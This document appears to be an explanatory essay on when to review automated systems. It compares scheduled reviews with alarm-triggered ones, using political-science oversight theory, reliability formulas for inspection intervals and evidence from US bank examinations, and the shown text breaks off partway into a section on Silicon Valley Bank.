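# Routine and exception-triggered review in the oversight of automated systems

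## Two ways to decide when to review a system

Oversight of an automated system means checking whether the system does what it should and correcting it when it does not. A system may make thousands of decisions a day and its overseers can examine only a few of them, so they need a rule for when to look. Two rules are common. A *routine review* happens on a set date or through random selection, whether or not anything seems wrong. An *exception-triggered review* happens in response to a signal, such as an incident, a complaint, a figure past some threshold or a major change to the system. The stated condition that starts such a review is its *trigger*. The choice between the two is much older than software, and most knowledge about it comes from inspections of organisations such as banks, airlines, hospitals and government agencies.

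### A loud fault and a silent one

Suppose a bank uses software to approve or reject about 200 loan applications each working day. One Monday, a bad update makes the program reject everybody. Applicants call to complain, branch staff notice that no loans are being approved, and by Tuesday the bank has restored the old version and rerun the 200 applications. The *detection delay*, the time between the start of a fault and its discovery, is a few hours. The fault is so obvious that the bank finds it without a scheduled review.

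Now suppose the program gradually starts to misjudge people who live on several part-time jobs. Of the thousand who apply each month, the bank should approve 600 but approves only 540. It refuses the other 460, including 60 it should have approved. None of the 460 can tell whether their refusal was a mistake, so nobody rings the bank. This is a *silent fault*, one that does harm without producing an alarm, complaint or visible incident. By the fourth month it has caused more wrongful refusals than the Monday fault did, and the bank has corrected none of them.

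A threshold on this group's approval rate would reveal the fault, but only if someone designing the triggers had thought to monitor the group. A routine review doesn't require that foresight, but it may not make the fault obvious. An auditor who randomly draws 300 of the month's 4,200 files and decides them again by hand can expect to find about four of the 60 wrong refusals, which is few enough that they could pass for ordinary error. The auditor also does the same work in months when nothing is wrong, so the interval between reviews matters a great deal.

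### Who is looking

Operators, firms and public bodies all face this choice. At a bank, for example, the loan officer who watches the program's decisions can read every fiftieth file or only the ones that applicants dispute. The bank can audit its own system once a year or after a jump in complaints. The banking supervisor can inspect the bank on a fixed cycle or when something has gone wrong.

Few public bodies have the staff to inspect everyone. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit schemes in fields from accounting to nursing homes, and found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rough estimate of risk more often than they cover everyone. Some bodies combine routine and triggered reviews. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics, which checks the ethics programmes of federal agencies, planned to review each agency at least once every four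 years, and reserved the right to review one at other times if it saw signs of serious deficiencies.

A signal can also reach one level and stop there. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes a congressional investigation into "I'm 10-15", a Facebook group linked to misconduct at U.S. Customs and Border Protection. The investigators' report indicated that the agency had known of the misconduct for years before the group became public knowledge, and had been lenient in punishing it. The agency did not *escalate* the information, which means passing it to people with more authority, time or expertise. A trigger for review at the top is of little use when nobody lower down escalates.

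Evidence from one level of oversight may not apply to another. For example, a loan officer may miss a fault because of boredom and a supervisor may miss the same fault because of understaffing, so a remedy for boredom will not help the supervisor.

### What a review is for

A review is meant to find faults, but it can also deter neglect. Deterrence carries over from organisations to software only through the people and firms behind the software. A loan-scoring program will not score more carefully because an audit is due, but the people who maintain it may test their updates better if they expect one.

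The purpose of review that overseers most easily forget is keeping themselves informed. Someone who has not looked at a system for two years may not know how it normally works, or what to ask when an alarm comes. The congressional committees that oversee the intelligence agencies have had this trouble. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) reports former senator Mike DeWine's complaint that intelligence officials answered senators only if they knew the right questions to ask. Some overseers preferred not to know. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reports that in 1973 the head of the CIA tried to give Senator John Stennis, one of the agency's leading overseers, a full account of operations abroad. Stennis told him to go ahead with them but not to tell him about them.

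Exception-triggered review can serve the first two purposes. It finds obvious faults quickly, and an official who expects someone to raise an alarm has a reason to behave well. It probably serves the third purpose poorly, because an overseer who sees a system only when it fails learns mostly about its failures.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known argument for waiting for alarms comes from political science. In the 1960s and 1970s, scholars commonly believed that Congress neglected its duty to supervise executive agencies. Johnson cites a 1968 study that called oversight "the neglected function" and a 1974 internal House study that was at least as critical. McCubbins and Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that the critics had been looking for the wrong activity.

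McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two forms of congressional oversight. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations of its goals and discourage further ones. It reads documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress waits for others to raise complaints. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse an agency of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

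Patrols correspond roughly to routine review, and alarms to exception-triggered review. But an officer can patrol on a hunch, without a schedule. And in McCubbins and Schwartz's account, a person or a group always raises the alarm, whereas a bank can set a trigger on a number that its own computers report.

Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out the assumptions behind McCubbins and Schwartz's argument. Congress can use both forms of oversight, its members want re-election and so seek credit and avoid blame, and the agencies act as Congress's agents. These assumptions lead fairly directly to a preference for alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that no voter minds, while an alarm identifies a problem that a voter does mind, and the legislator who fixes it can claim the credit. Interest groups also do most of the work of watching. McCubbins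 and Schwartz added that alarms may also work better, because laws often state their goals so vaguely that nobody can say whether an agency has violated them until someone complains. On this view, Congress had chosen the form of oversight that took less work and brought more reward, rather than neglecting oversight.

These points don't all hold equally well outside a legislature. The point about wasted effort holds for any overseer short of time. The point about reducing the burden of oversight is weaker than it looks, since the alarm system shifts the work of watching to other people rather than removing it. The point about credit applies to politicians, and it explains what legislators like, which may differ from what works. Grossman and Simon make this complaint about intelligence oversight. The greatest intelligence successes are prevented attacks, which the public never hears of, so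 members of Congress win attention only by responding to failures.

The theory has also become less accurate as a description of Congress. Johnson reports data published in 1990 by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, which showed that patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, at least in the domestic policy areas he studied. Aberbach's explanation was that voters had grown disenchanted with government, so members could now earn credit for looking for problems. By this account, members still wanted credit from voters, as McCubbins and Schwartz had assumed, but now had reason to patrol rather than wait for alarms.

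Their most important assumption for the oversight of automated systems is about third parties. Someone outside the agency must notice the harm, connect it with the agency, have the means to complain, and find someone who will listen. Farmers' associations and trade unions can often do all of this.

### Whether to believe the alarm

Ten years later, McCubbins and Arthur Lupia addressed the problem that the person who pulls the alarm may be lying. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) begins with the three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, which takes time and gives up much of the benefit of delegating. She can ask the agency, which knows the most but may withhold information. Or she can listen to an informed third party, who also has their own interests.

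The model treats policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. The legislator and the informant each want an outcome as close as possible to their own preferred point. An agency has proposed a policy to replace the status quo, and only the informant knows where the proposal lies on the line. The informant tells the legislator whether the proposal is better for the legislator than the status quo, but may lie. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an informant caught lying receives a penalty *t*. The legislator can still spend resources to examine the proposal herself before she accepts or rejects it.

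The expected penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*, and the most a liar can gain is the distance between the proposal and the status quo. If the penalty is 0.4 and the chance of exposure is one in four, the expected penalty is 0.1. An informant then has no reason to lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the status quo, but may still gain by lying about one farther away. A legislator who hears "better" can conclude that either the report is true or the proposal is more than 0.1 from the status quo.

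Besides penalties and the chance of verification, Lupia and McCubbins identify two conditions that help an overseer learn from an alarm. An informed party has done something visible and costly, since people seldom spend money on trivial matters, or the informant probably shares her goals. Except in some extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, she learns nothing from the alarm. If direct monitoring is also too expensive, she gives up control by delegating.

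The condition about verification suggests that the two kinds of review depend on each other. Lupia and McCubbins would verify alarms by setting rival informants against one another, which works where an issue matters to several well-informed groups. Elsewhere, an overseer who sometimes inspects the system directly could verify the alarms and so make them more believable.

Other scholars have questioned the motives of the people who raise alarms. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that these people are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, typically as winners or losers from a regulation, and that their views will usually be more extreme than those of Congress or the agency. The two sides are also often unequal. Organised producers have the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to protect, while unorganised consumers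 must first work to find out how it would affect them.

Cameron and Gordon (2021) review two later findings in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. Canice Prendergast showed that an agency's clients complain when it denies them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake. At the bank, this means no one reports a wrongly approved loan, at least until the borrower stops paying. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec studied dissenting judges as alarms for the U.S. Supreme Court. They found that a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court starts to ignore the dissents.

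### When people cannot tell that a system has wronged them

All these replies concern an informant who knows something and may misreport it, but a silent fault has no informant. The closest parallel in the literature on Congress is again intelligence, where secrecy hides the harm from almost everyone outside. Grossman and Simon quote former senator Bob Graham, who called intelligence "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. They conclude that the fire-alarm model is flawed where so few people can raise the alarm. Discovery can take many years. The FBI ran smear campaigns against civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War and others from 1956 to 1971, and by Johnson's account the Bureau's own documents stunned the senators who investigated in 1975. Asking the agency is not much of a substitute for outside alarms. Mary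 Sturtevant, a committee staff member, wrote in 1992 that the committee depended especially on information from the agencies it hoped to oversee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013).

Automated decisions produce a similar blindness, often unintentionally. Raji and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms, and that communities who suspect harm struggle to find concrete evidence or even the vocabulary to describe it. The refused part-time worker may not know that a program made the decision. If she does complain, she meets hardly any of Lupia and McCubbins's conditions. Every refused applicant would like the refusal to be a mistake, a phone call takes little effort, and she has no reputation with the bank to lose. Nobody could verify her claim without comparing thousands of files that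 only the bank holds.

Complaints remain worth collecting. In the research that Raji and colleagues review, complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and reports to the U.S. vaccine side-effects database pointed to real safety problems. But the people who complain are not a representative sample of the people harmed. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report poor street conditions to their city's hotline. The evidence on financial complaints is mixed. Recent studies of complaints to a federal consumer bureau found a similar bias, but in the bureau's early years complaints seemed, if anything, to come more often from minority neighbourhoods.

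One way to avoid depending on the injured party is for auditors to systematically sample and examine officials' discretionary decisions, as Cuellar (2006) proposed. This is a patrol in the strict sense, since it doesn't require anyone to have noticed a problem, but the auditor has to measure the right thing. For years, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face-recognition software without comparing error rates between demographic groups. As Raji and colleagues recount, the test therefore did not reveal that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The institute began to measure the difference only after outside researchers had published their own audit.

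## Choosing the interval between scheduled reviews

An auditor who samples a bank's loan files on a schedule has to choose the *review interval*, the time between one routine review and the next. If it is short, the bank pays for many reviews that find nothing, and if it is long, undetected faults go on doing harm. Engineers have studied this choice since the 1950s, and their simplest method uses three numbers.

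### The basic trade-off

Suppose faults arise in a system *L* times a year on average, and each does harm worth *h* per year until someone finds it. A review costs *c*, finds every fault present, and takes place every *T* years.

A fault can start at any point between two reviews. One that starts just after a review lasts almost *T* years, and one that starts just before the next review lasts hardly any time, so the mean detection delay is about *T*/2. The average fault then costs *hT*/2, and a year's faults cost *LhT*/2. Reviews happen 1/*T* times a year and cost *c*/*T*. The total yearly cost is

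*c*/*T* + *LhT*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* adds as much to one as it takes from the other, which happens when *c*/*T*² = *Lh*/2. The best interval is therefore

*T* = √(2*c*/(*Lh*)).

Suppose a review of the bank's lending program costs 50,000 dollars, a silent fault arises once every two years (*L* = 0.5), and an undetected fault costs 400,000 a year. Then 2*c* is 100,000 and *Lh* is 200,000, so the best interval is √0.5 years, or about 8.5 months. The bank spends about 70,700 a year on reviews and loses the same amount to faults it has not yet found, for a total of about 141,000.

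The bank can depart from the 8.5-month interval by a few months at little extra cost. Reviews every six months or every twelve would each cost 150,000 a year in total, 6% more than the minimum. Reviews every two years would cost 225,000. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimates also have a reduced effect on the result. A fault rate four times as high only halves the best interval. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding between monthly and yearly reviews than between eight months and nine.

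The best interval depends on whose harm and time are counted. Refused applicants bear much of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the bank counts only a quarter of the total harm, its best interval for the same program doubles to 17 months. Reviews also take time from the people under review, which counts against reviewing more often. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes this point about AI developers, where more frequent audits mean more interviews and document requests for the teams that do the safety work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) applies the same trade-off to a person supervising an AI agent through a long task, with the burden of confirming steps and the effort of recovering from errors in place of money.

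### The inspection problem in engineering

The formula comes from reliability theory, the mathematical study of how equipment fails. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) traces its history. In 1956 Savage proposed a model for inspecting standby equipment such as fire-fighting apparatus. Barlow and Hunter (1960) weighed a fixed cost per inspection against a constant loss per unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed, and derived the square-root interval for equipment that fails at a constant rate. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan extended the model to equipment whose failure rate changes with age.

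The square-root formula is an approximation that works best when reviews are much more frequent than faults. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's book *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the exact condition for a constant failure rate. In the notation used here, it is *e*^(*LT*) − (1 + *LT*) = *Lc*/*h*. For the bank, the exact condition gives an interval of 8.0 months instead of 8.5. Nakagawa also notes that the approximate formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often a business should reorder stock.

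Barlow, Hunter and Proschan showed that for equipment that wears out, the best intervals between checks get shorter over time. In one of Nakagawa's examples, the first check comes after 206 units of time, and the next three follow at gaps of 102, 85 and 75. Software doesn't wear out, and a program may be most likely to go wrong just after an update. Munford studied a rule that could handle either pattern, scheduling each review for when the chance of a failure since the previous review reaches a fixed level. For a program whose faults cluster after updates, this would mean frequent reviews just after an update and longer gaps later.

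Calculating an optimal schedule often saves little. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, found that for one type of ageing equipment, three approximate schedules cost at most half a percent more than the best possible one. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites similar findings for single structural components, where inspections at fixed intervals cost about as much as a computed optimum. However, Munford warns that for some ageing equipment even the best fixed interval costs considerably more than a varying one.

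Munford's own addition to the model probably matters more for automated decisions. A factory that discovers a fault often cannot tell when it began, so it has to scrap or rework everything made since the last clean inspection. A bank that finds a fault in its lending program may have to redo every decision since the last clean review. The cost of a fault then depends on the whole interval rather than half of it, and the best interval is shorter by a factor of √2. If *h* is now the cost of redoing a year's decisions, and is still 400,000, the bank should review every six months.

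### Reviews that miss the fault

So far every review has found every fault. Suppose instead that each review finds a given fault with probability *p*, independently of what earlier reviews did. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to find the fault. The first comes after *T*/2 on average, and each of the remaining 1/*p* − 1 adds a full interval, so the mean detection delay is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

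With *p* = 0.5 the delay is 1.5*T*, three times as long as before. The best interval becomes √(*c*/(*Lh*(1/*p* − 1/2))), or about 4.9 months for the bank, and the yearly cost rises from 141,000 to 245,000. Kaio and Osaki derive the same interval by a different method.

Improving each review may save more than reviewing more often. If a review found everything but cost 150,000, the bank's yearly cost would also be 245,000, with one review every 15 months. The thorough review is therefore the better choice as long as it costs less than three times as much as the cheaper one.

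A clean result also means less when reviews can miss failures. Kaio and Osaki show that the first interval should be longer than later ones in this case, because a new system is known to work, whereas one that has passed an imperfect check may already have failed. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance of a miss, the first check comes after 15.1 units of time and later ones every 13.4.

Whatever hides a fault from one review often hides it from the next, so repeated reviews are not always fresh chances to find it, as the reasoning so far assumes. Bowel cancer screening provides evidence of this, because a common test looks for blood in the stool and some growths do not bleed. In *Nonbleeding adenomas*, van der Meulen, Lansdorp-Vogelaar and colleagues (2016) compared a simulation of repeated testing with a Dutch screening trial. When they treated each test as a fresh chance, the simulation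 predicted more findings in the second round than the trial had produced. They could match the trial by assuming that the test repeatedly missed 26% of advanced growths and 73% of less advanced ones. These percentages come from fitting the model, not from following individual growths. The estimated effect on deaths was modest. Testing every two years cut deaths from the cancer by 55% under this assumption, compared with 59% when each test was treated as a fresh chance.

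Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a 50% detection rate for a safety valve test can mean two things. The test may have a 50% chance of finding each fault, or it may be able to reveal half of all faults and never the other half. Faults that the test can never reveal stay hidden until a full overhaul or until someone needs the valve. In one of their examples, a yearly test can reveal 80% of faults and an overhaul every ten years reveals the rest. By their formula, the 20% that the test cannot reveal account for about 71% of the time the valve is out of order.

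The two meanings change the bank's best interval in opposite directions. If each review has an even chance of finding any fault, the best interval is 4.9 months. If the review method cannot detect half the faults, the best interval rises to 12 months, because reviews can reduce the harm from only the other half. If only a complete rebuild every ten years would expose the undetectable faults, they cost 500,000 a year however often the bank holds reviews. Reducing that cost requires a different method of review. Similarly, running the face-recognition tests more often would not have revealed the disparity between demographic groups, because the tests never compared them.

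Adding reviewers has a similar limit. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) points out that four inspectors who examine the same 100 flaws provide less information than one who examines 400 different flaws. Larger samples do reduce the risk of missing every failure by chance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an AI company's staff understand the research its AI systems produce. It calculates that if a quarter of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But if the auditors could recognise only half of the failures, the chance of detecting at least one would fall to about 90%, and a larger sample would not help them detect failures that their questions could not reveal.

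### Adding a trigger

Now suppose the bank's reviews again find every fault, and the bank also installs a trigger, such as an alert on sudden changes in approval rates. The trigger reveals a share *q* of faults immediately and at negligible cost. This leaves *L*(1 − *q*) faults a year for routine reviews to find, so the best interval grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.75, the interval doubles to about 17 months and the yearly cost halves to 71,000.

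The saving depends on the trigger still working. If it fails without anyone noticing, reviewers will find faults only at routine reviews, which now happen half as often.

| Yearly cost to the bank | Trigger works | Trigger has died |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 8.5 months | 88,000 | 141,000 |
| Review every 17 months | 71,000 | 177,000 |

A bank that relies on a dead trigger therefore does worse than one that never had a trigger, which would review every 8.5 months and pay 141,000. Keeping the 8.5-month interval after installing the trigger costs an extra 17,000 to 18,000 a year while the trigger works, but saves about 35,000 a year if it is dead. The longer interval is cheaper on average as long as the chance that the trigger is dead stays below one in three. The bank can also choose an interval between the two by discounting *q*. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the trigger is dead,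 it should treat *q* as 0.675, which gives an interval of about 15 months.

Exception triggers can fail unnoticed. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working shortly before a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. An operator who sees no alarms cannot tell from the screen whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has crashed. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, the company ran no periodic diagnostics on the alarm processor. Its computer support staff did not know for at least 40 minutes that the alarms had failed, and then did not effectively tell the operators.

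A trigger therefore needs routine reviews of its own, and the same formula can set the interval. While its trigger is not working, the bank loses an extra 106,000 a year. If the trigger stops working once every five years on average and a test with a planted fault costs 1,000, the bank should test it about every four months, far more often than it reviews the lending program.

A signal too weak to reveal a fault by itself can still bring a review forward. Pollock and Alden (1995), in *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics*, considered a factory machine that gives unreliable signs of failure. The overseer updates the probability that the machine has failed after each observation, and checks the machine once that probability passes a threshold. If the signals carry no information, the probability rises only with time, and for a constant failure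 rate the rule amounts to checking at fixed intervals.

The bank's 8.5-month schedule amounts to reviewing when the chance that a fault has arisen since the last clean review reaches about 30%. After four months that chance is about 15%. If complaints then jump to a level three times as likely with a fault as without one, the odds of a fault triple and its probability rises to about 35%. This is above the threshold, so the bank should review at once. Months with few complaints should lower the probability in the same way and let the bank wait longer, but only if the complaints line works.

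A review triggered by a signal can also miss the fault. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) gives the example of engineers who reboot a faulty device on a satellite and see it work normally for a while. If a triggered review finds nothing, the overseer should still keep some of the suspicion that prompted it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the overseer knows how often faults arise and how much harm they do. Researchers have measured how quickly the findings of bank examinations go out of date, but the overseer of a new program may have to guess. Munford describes one response, proposed by Derman in 1961, which is to choose the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost, given only an upper limit on how long the equipment can last. The formula also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. If a fault does more damage each month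 than the month before, long intervals are worse than the formula implies.

Choosing the cheapest interval is least suitable for faults that do no harm until an emergency and then cause a disaster. A hospital's backup generator can be broken for months without harming anyone, until the power fails. Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, calculated the cheapest interval for such a generator. In one example, raising the cost of a failure during a power cut from 150 to 350 dollars shortened the interval by only a quarter, from 439 hours to 330. Nakagawa also proposed setting a limit on the chance that the generator is broken when the power fails, and choosing the longest interval that stays within that limit. For a generator that breaks once every two years on average and that staff can repair at once, a limit of 1% means a check about every 15 days. This avoids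 putting a price on the disaster, but someone must still decide what risk is acceptable.

Finally, the formula assumes that faults are equally likely to start on any day. If a program's maintainers test updates less carefully after a review than before it, more faults will start early in the interval, and the mean detection delay will be longer than *T*/2.

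## What bank examinations show about the interval

US law limits how long a bank can go without an examination, and Congress has changed the limit several times since 1991, so similar banks have had different review intervals. This has let economists measure how quickly a review's findings go out of date and how much harm a longer interval does, both of which the overseer of a new program has to guess.

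### How a bank examination works

Each US commercial bank has one main federal supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks.

In an on-site examination, a team visits the bank to check that its financial reports are accurate and to look at what the reports leave out, such as its internal controls. The examiners then rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials give the CAMELS rating its name. Each area and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5. Hirtle and Kovner explain in *Bank Supervision* (2020) that the overall score reflects the examiners' judgement and isn't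 an average of the six. The ratings are confidential. Supervisors can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential instruction to fix a particular problem, and can escalate to a public order or a fine if the bank fails to fix it.

Since 1992, supervisors have had to examine most banks at least once every 12 months. A small bank can go 18 months if it has plenty of capital, good ratings, no formal enforcement order against it and no recent change of owner. The size limit for this exception started at $100 million in assets and is now $6 billion. Supervisors plan examinations months ahead, and moving one usually means moving others.

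Between visits, supervisors rely on *off-site monitoring*, which means watching a bank through the data it reports. Banks file detailed accounts every quarter, and supervisors use statistical models to identify banks whose figures look unusual. They can then examine those banks earlier than scheduled. The US system combines routine review with a trigger, but the trigger depends on figures the bank supplies.

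*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* suggests that this dependence matters. It examines a cut in off-site monitoring in 2006, when the Federal Reserve stopped requiring detailed reports from bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets between $150 million and $500 million. The paper compares companies just below the new limit with those just above it. Those below set aside less money for bad loans than their circumstances predicted, which made their earnings look better. The paper interprets this as managers hiding poor results. It also expresses doubt that off-site monitoring can replace visits as a way to limit risk.

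### How quickly findings go out of date

An examination describes a bank on one date, but the bank keeps changing. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, measured how long the description stays useful. They used about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to build two statistical models that predicted the overall rating each bank received. The first model used the bank's latest reported figures, much as off-site monitoring does. The second added the rating from the bank's previous examination. If the old rating improved the prediction, the previous examination still provided information that was missing from the bank's reports.

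Hirtle and Lopez fitted both models to one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's. In the 1990 test, the second model typically gave the correct rating about 17% more probability than the first did when the previous rating was a year old. The advantage fell to 3% when the previous rating was seven quarters old, and at eight quarters the second model did slightly worse than the first. In most years, adding a rating more than three years old made the predictions significantly less accurate.

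Over the whole period, a bank's old rating stopped being useful after six to twelve quarters, or one and a half to three years. The limit was six or seven quarters in 1990 and 1991, when many banks were in difficulty, and ten to twelve quarters later in the decade. For banks previously rated 3, 4 or 5, it was only three to six quarters, whatever the state of the industry. This fits the interval formula, under which reviews should be more frequent where faults arise more often.

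These figures are upper limits on the review interval, since they mark the point where nothing useful remains. Lopez (1999), in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, concludes that supervisors should return sooner, and that the yearly examination required by the 1991 law was reasonable. The study doesn't show exactly how much sooner, because it didn't measure what examinations cost or what harm they prevent.

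The result also depends on what the rating is used for. Hirtle and Lopez cite research by Cole and Gunther, which found that public financial data predicted bank failures better than the previous rating did once that rating was more than one or two quarters old. A second difficulty is that supervisors did not choose review dates at random. They could visit a bank early if they were worried about it, so the banks with the oldest ratings may have differed from the rest in ways that the models missed.

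The overseer of an automated system could run the same test. If adding last year's audit to the monitoring data improves predictions of this year's audit results, last year's findings are still useful. The range of six to twelve quarters doesn't apply to automated systems, because a bank's loans usually change over months or years, while an update can change a program in an afternoon. The difference between strong and weak banks is more likely to apply, since overseers have less reason to trust an old review of a system with known problems.

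### Whether more frequent examinations help

Old findings matter only if an earlier examination would have changed something. Comparing frequently and rarely examined banks does not show whether it would have. Supervisors examine troubled banks more often, so frequent examinations could look useless or even harmful in such a comparison.

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by comparing banks just below and just above the size limit for the 18-month cycle. They studied about 7,500 banks from 1994 to 2012 and kept only those that met every other condition for the longer cycle. Banks just on either side of the limit should be much alike, except that supervisors must visit the larger ones every year. The legal difference is six months, but banks just above the limit went only about 98 fewer days between examinations.

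Rezende and Wu divided the difference in bank performance at the asset limit by the difference in the interval between examinations. The limit rose from 250 million dollars to 500 million during the period, so a bank with 300 million in assets needed a yearly examination in 2005 but could wait 18 months in 2007. The change let them subtract any difference between banks above and below each limit that was unrelated to examinations.

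Their estimates for an interval 100 days shorter are large:

| Measure of performance | Change | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) | up 1.68 percentage points | about 12% |
| Non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | down 0.64 points | about 1% |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | down 0.09 points | about 0.4% |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | down 0.16 points | about 0.4% |

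An ordinary comparison that did not use the size limit showed almost no effect on any of these measures. Three years after the measured interval, the effect on profit had disappeared, but non-performing loans were still 0.43 points lower.

As a check, Rezende and Wu looked only at banks within 50 million dollars of either limit and found larger effects. They also looked at national banks alone, because these do not alternate between state and federal examiners. There the effect on profit was the same size but just short of statistical significance, and the effect on non-performing loans fell to 0.42 points. In a conference discussion of the paper, Sun (2014) suggested that banks might deliberately stay small enough to avoid yearly visits. If many did, they should bunch just below the limit, but Rezende and Wu found no sign of that.

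Other doubts are harder to remove. Emmons (2012), who discussed an earlier draft, asked whether larger banks might simply perform better. The moving limit helps with this, but it moved only once in the main analysis, shortly before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. If the crisis affected banks above and below 250 or 500 million dollars differently, the estimated effect of examinations could include effects of the crisis.

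The cut in off-site reporting may also confound the estimates. It took effect in 2006 too, with the same 500 million dollar threshold, although the threshold applied to the holding company's assets, not the bank's. Some banks just below the threshold may therefore have lost detailed reporting and yearly examinations at about the same time. It is hard to say which way this would bias the estimates, because weaker monitoring might have led these banks to take more risk but also gave them more freedom to understate their losses.

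The size of the effects is a reason for caution too. A cut of 0.64 points would remove more than half of an average bank's non-performing loans, which is a large effect for a change of about three months in the interval. Sun pointed out that banks have incentives in how they report loan losses, so part of the drop may come from reporting rather than from the loans themselves. Loan losses alone also don't easily explain the profit estimate. For a bank whose equity is a tenth of its assets, 1.68 points of return on equity is about 0.17% of assets a year. The money set aside for losses fell by 0.16% of loans, which is a smaller share of assets because loans are only part of them.

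The paper seems to have remained a working paper. Conference slides by Rezende and Wu (2014) give the same main estimates, and later studies cite the 2014 version. The paper's data also come from small, healthy banks near two size limits, so they provide little evidence about very large banks or weak ones.

Research on larger banks supports the finding on risk but not the one on profit. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the examiners' time, with similar banks that don't rank among the largest in theirs. The banks with more supervision were less risky and about as profitable. Hirtle and Kovner find the same pattern across the wider literature, though the evidence is mixed on whether closer supervision reduces lending. The finding on risk therefore looks fairly secure, but the gain of 1.68 points in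 return on equity does not.

If examinations work, the reason they work matters for other kinds of oversight. Rezende and Wu suggest that examiners give banks useful information and press them to correct problems, which requires reviewers who know enough to give good advice. Sun's alternative explanation is that managers behave better because they expect a visit, which requires only that the people under review expect reviewers to notice neglect and act on it.

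### When the examiners left

Events in 1983 provide stronger evidence that banks respond to the presence of supervisors. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks then supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans. One of these regional banks moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas at short notice. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the bank's supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 institutions across five states.

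Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted less than a day. Institutions there then moved into riskier property lending, such as construction and commercial building loans. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these investments had risen by about 7 percentage points relative to institutions elsewhere. Early in 1986, other districts lent the region 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the increase in risk-taking stopped when they arrived.

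Texas had an oil and property boom in these years, which could have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil, and still found the effect. They found no such change at similar commercial banks, which were in the same district but had a different supervisor. The institutions that took more risk were later more likely to fail, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund more. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions.

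This was a much larger change than lengthening the interval from 12 to 18 months. The district lost many of its examinations and also the people who could order corrections, so the study can't separate the effect of the interval from that of weaker enforcement. Congress had also recently allowed these institutions to make riskier loans, and many had little capital to lose. The loss of deterrence is the part that carries over to automated systems, and it may matter most where other people will bear the losses.

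### Silicon Valley Bank

More frequent reviews help less when overseers are slow to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew about $40 billion. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review. The bank was far too large to qualify for the 18-month examination cycle, and a dedicated team of supervisors examined different parts of it during the year.

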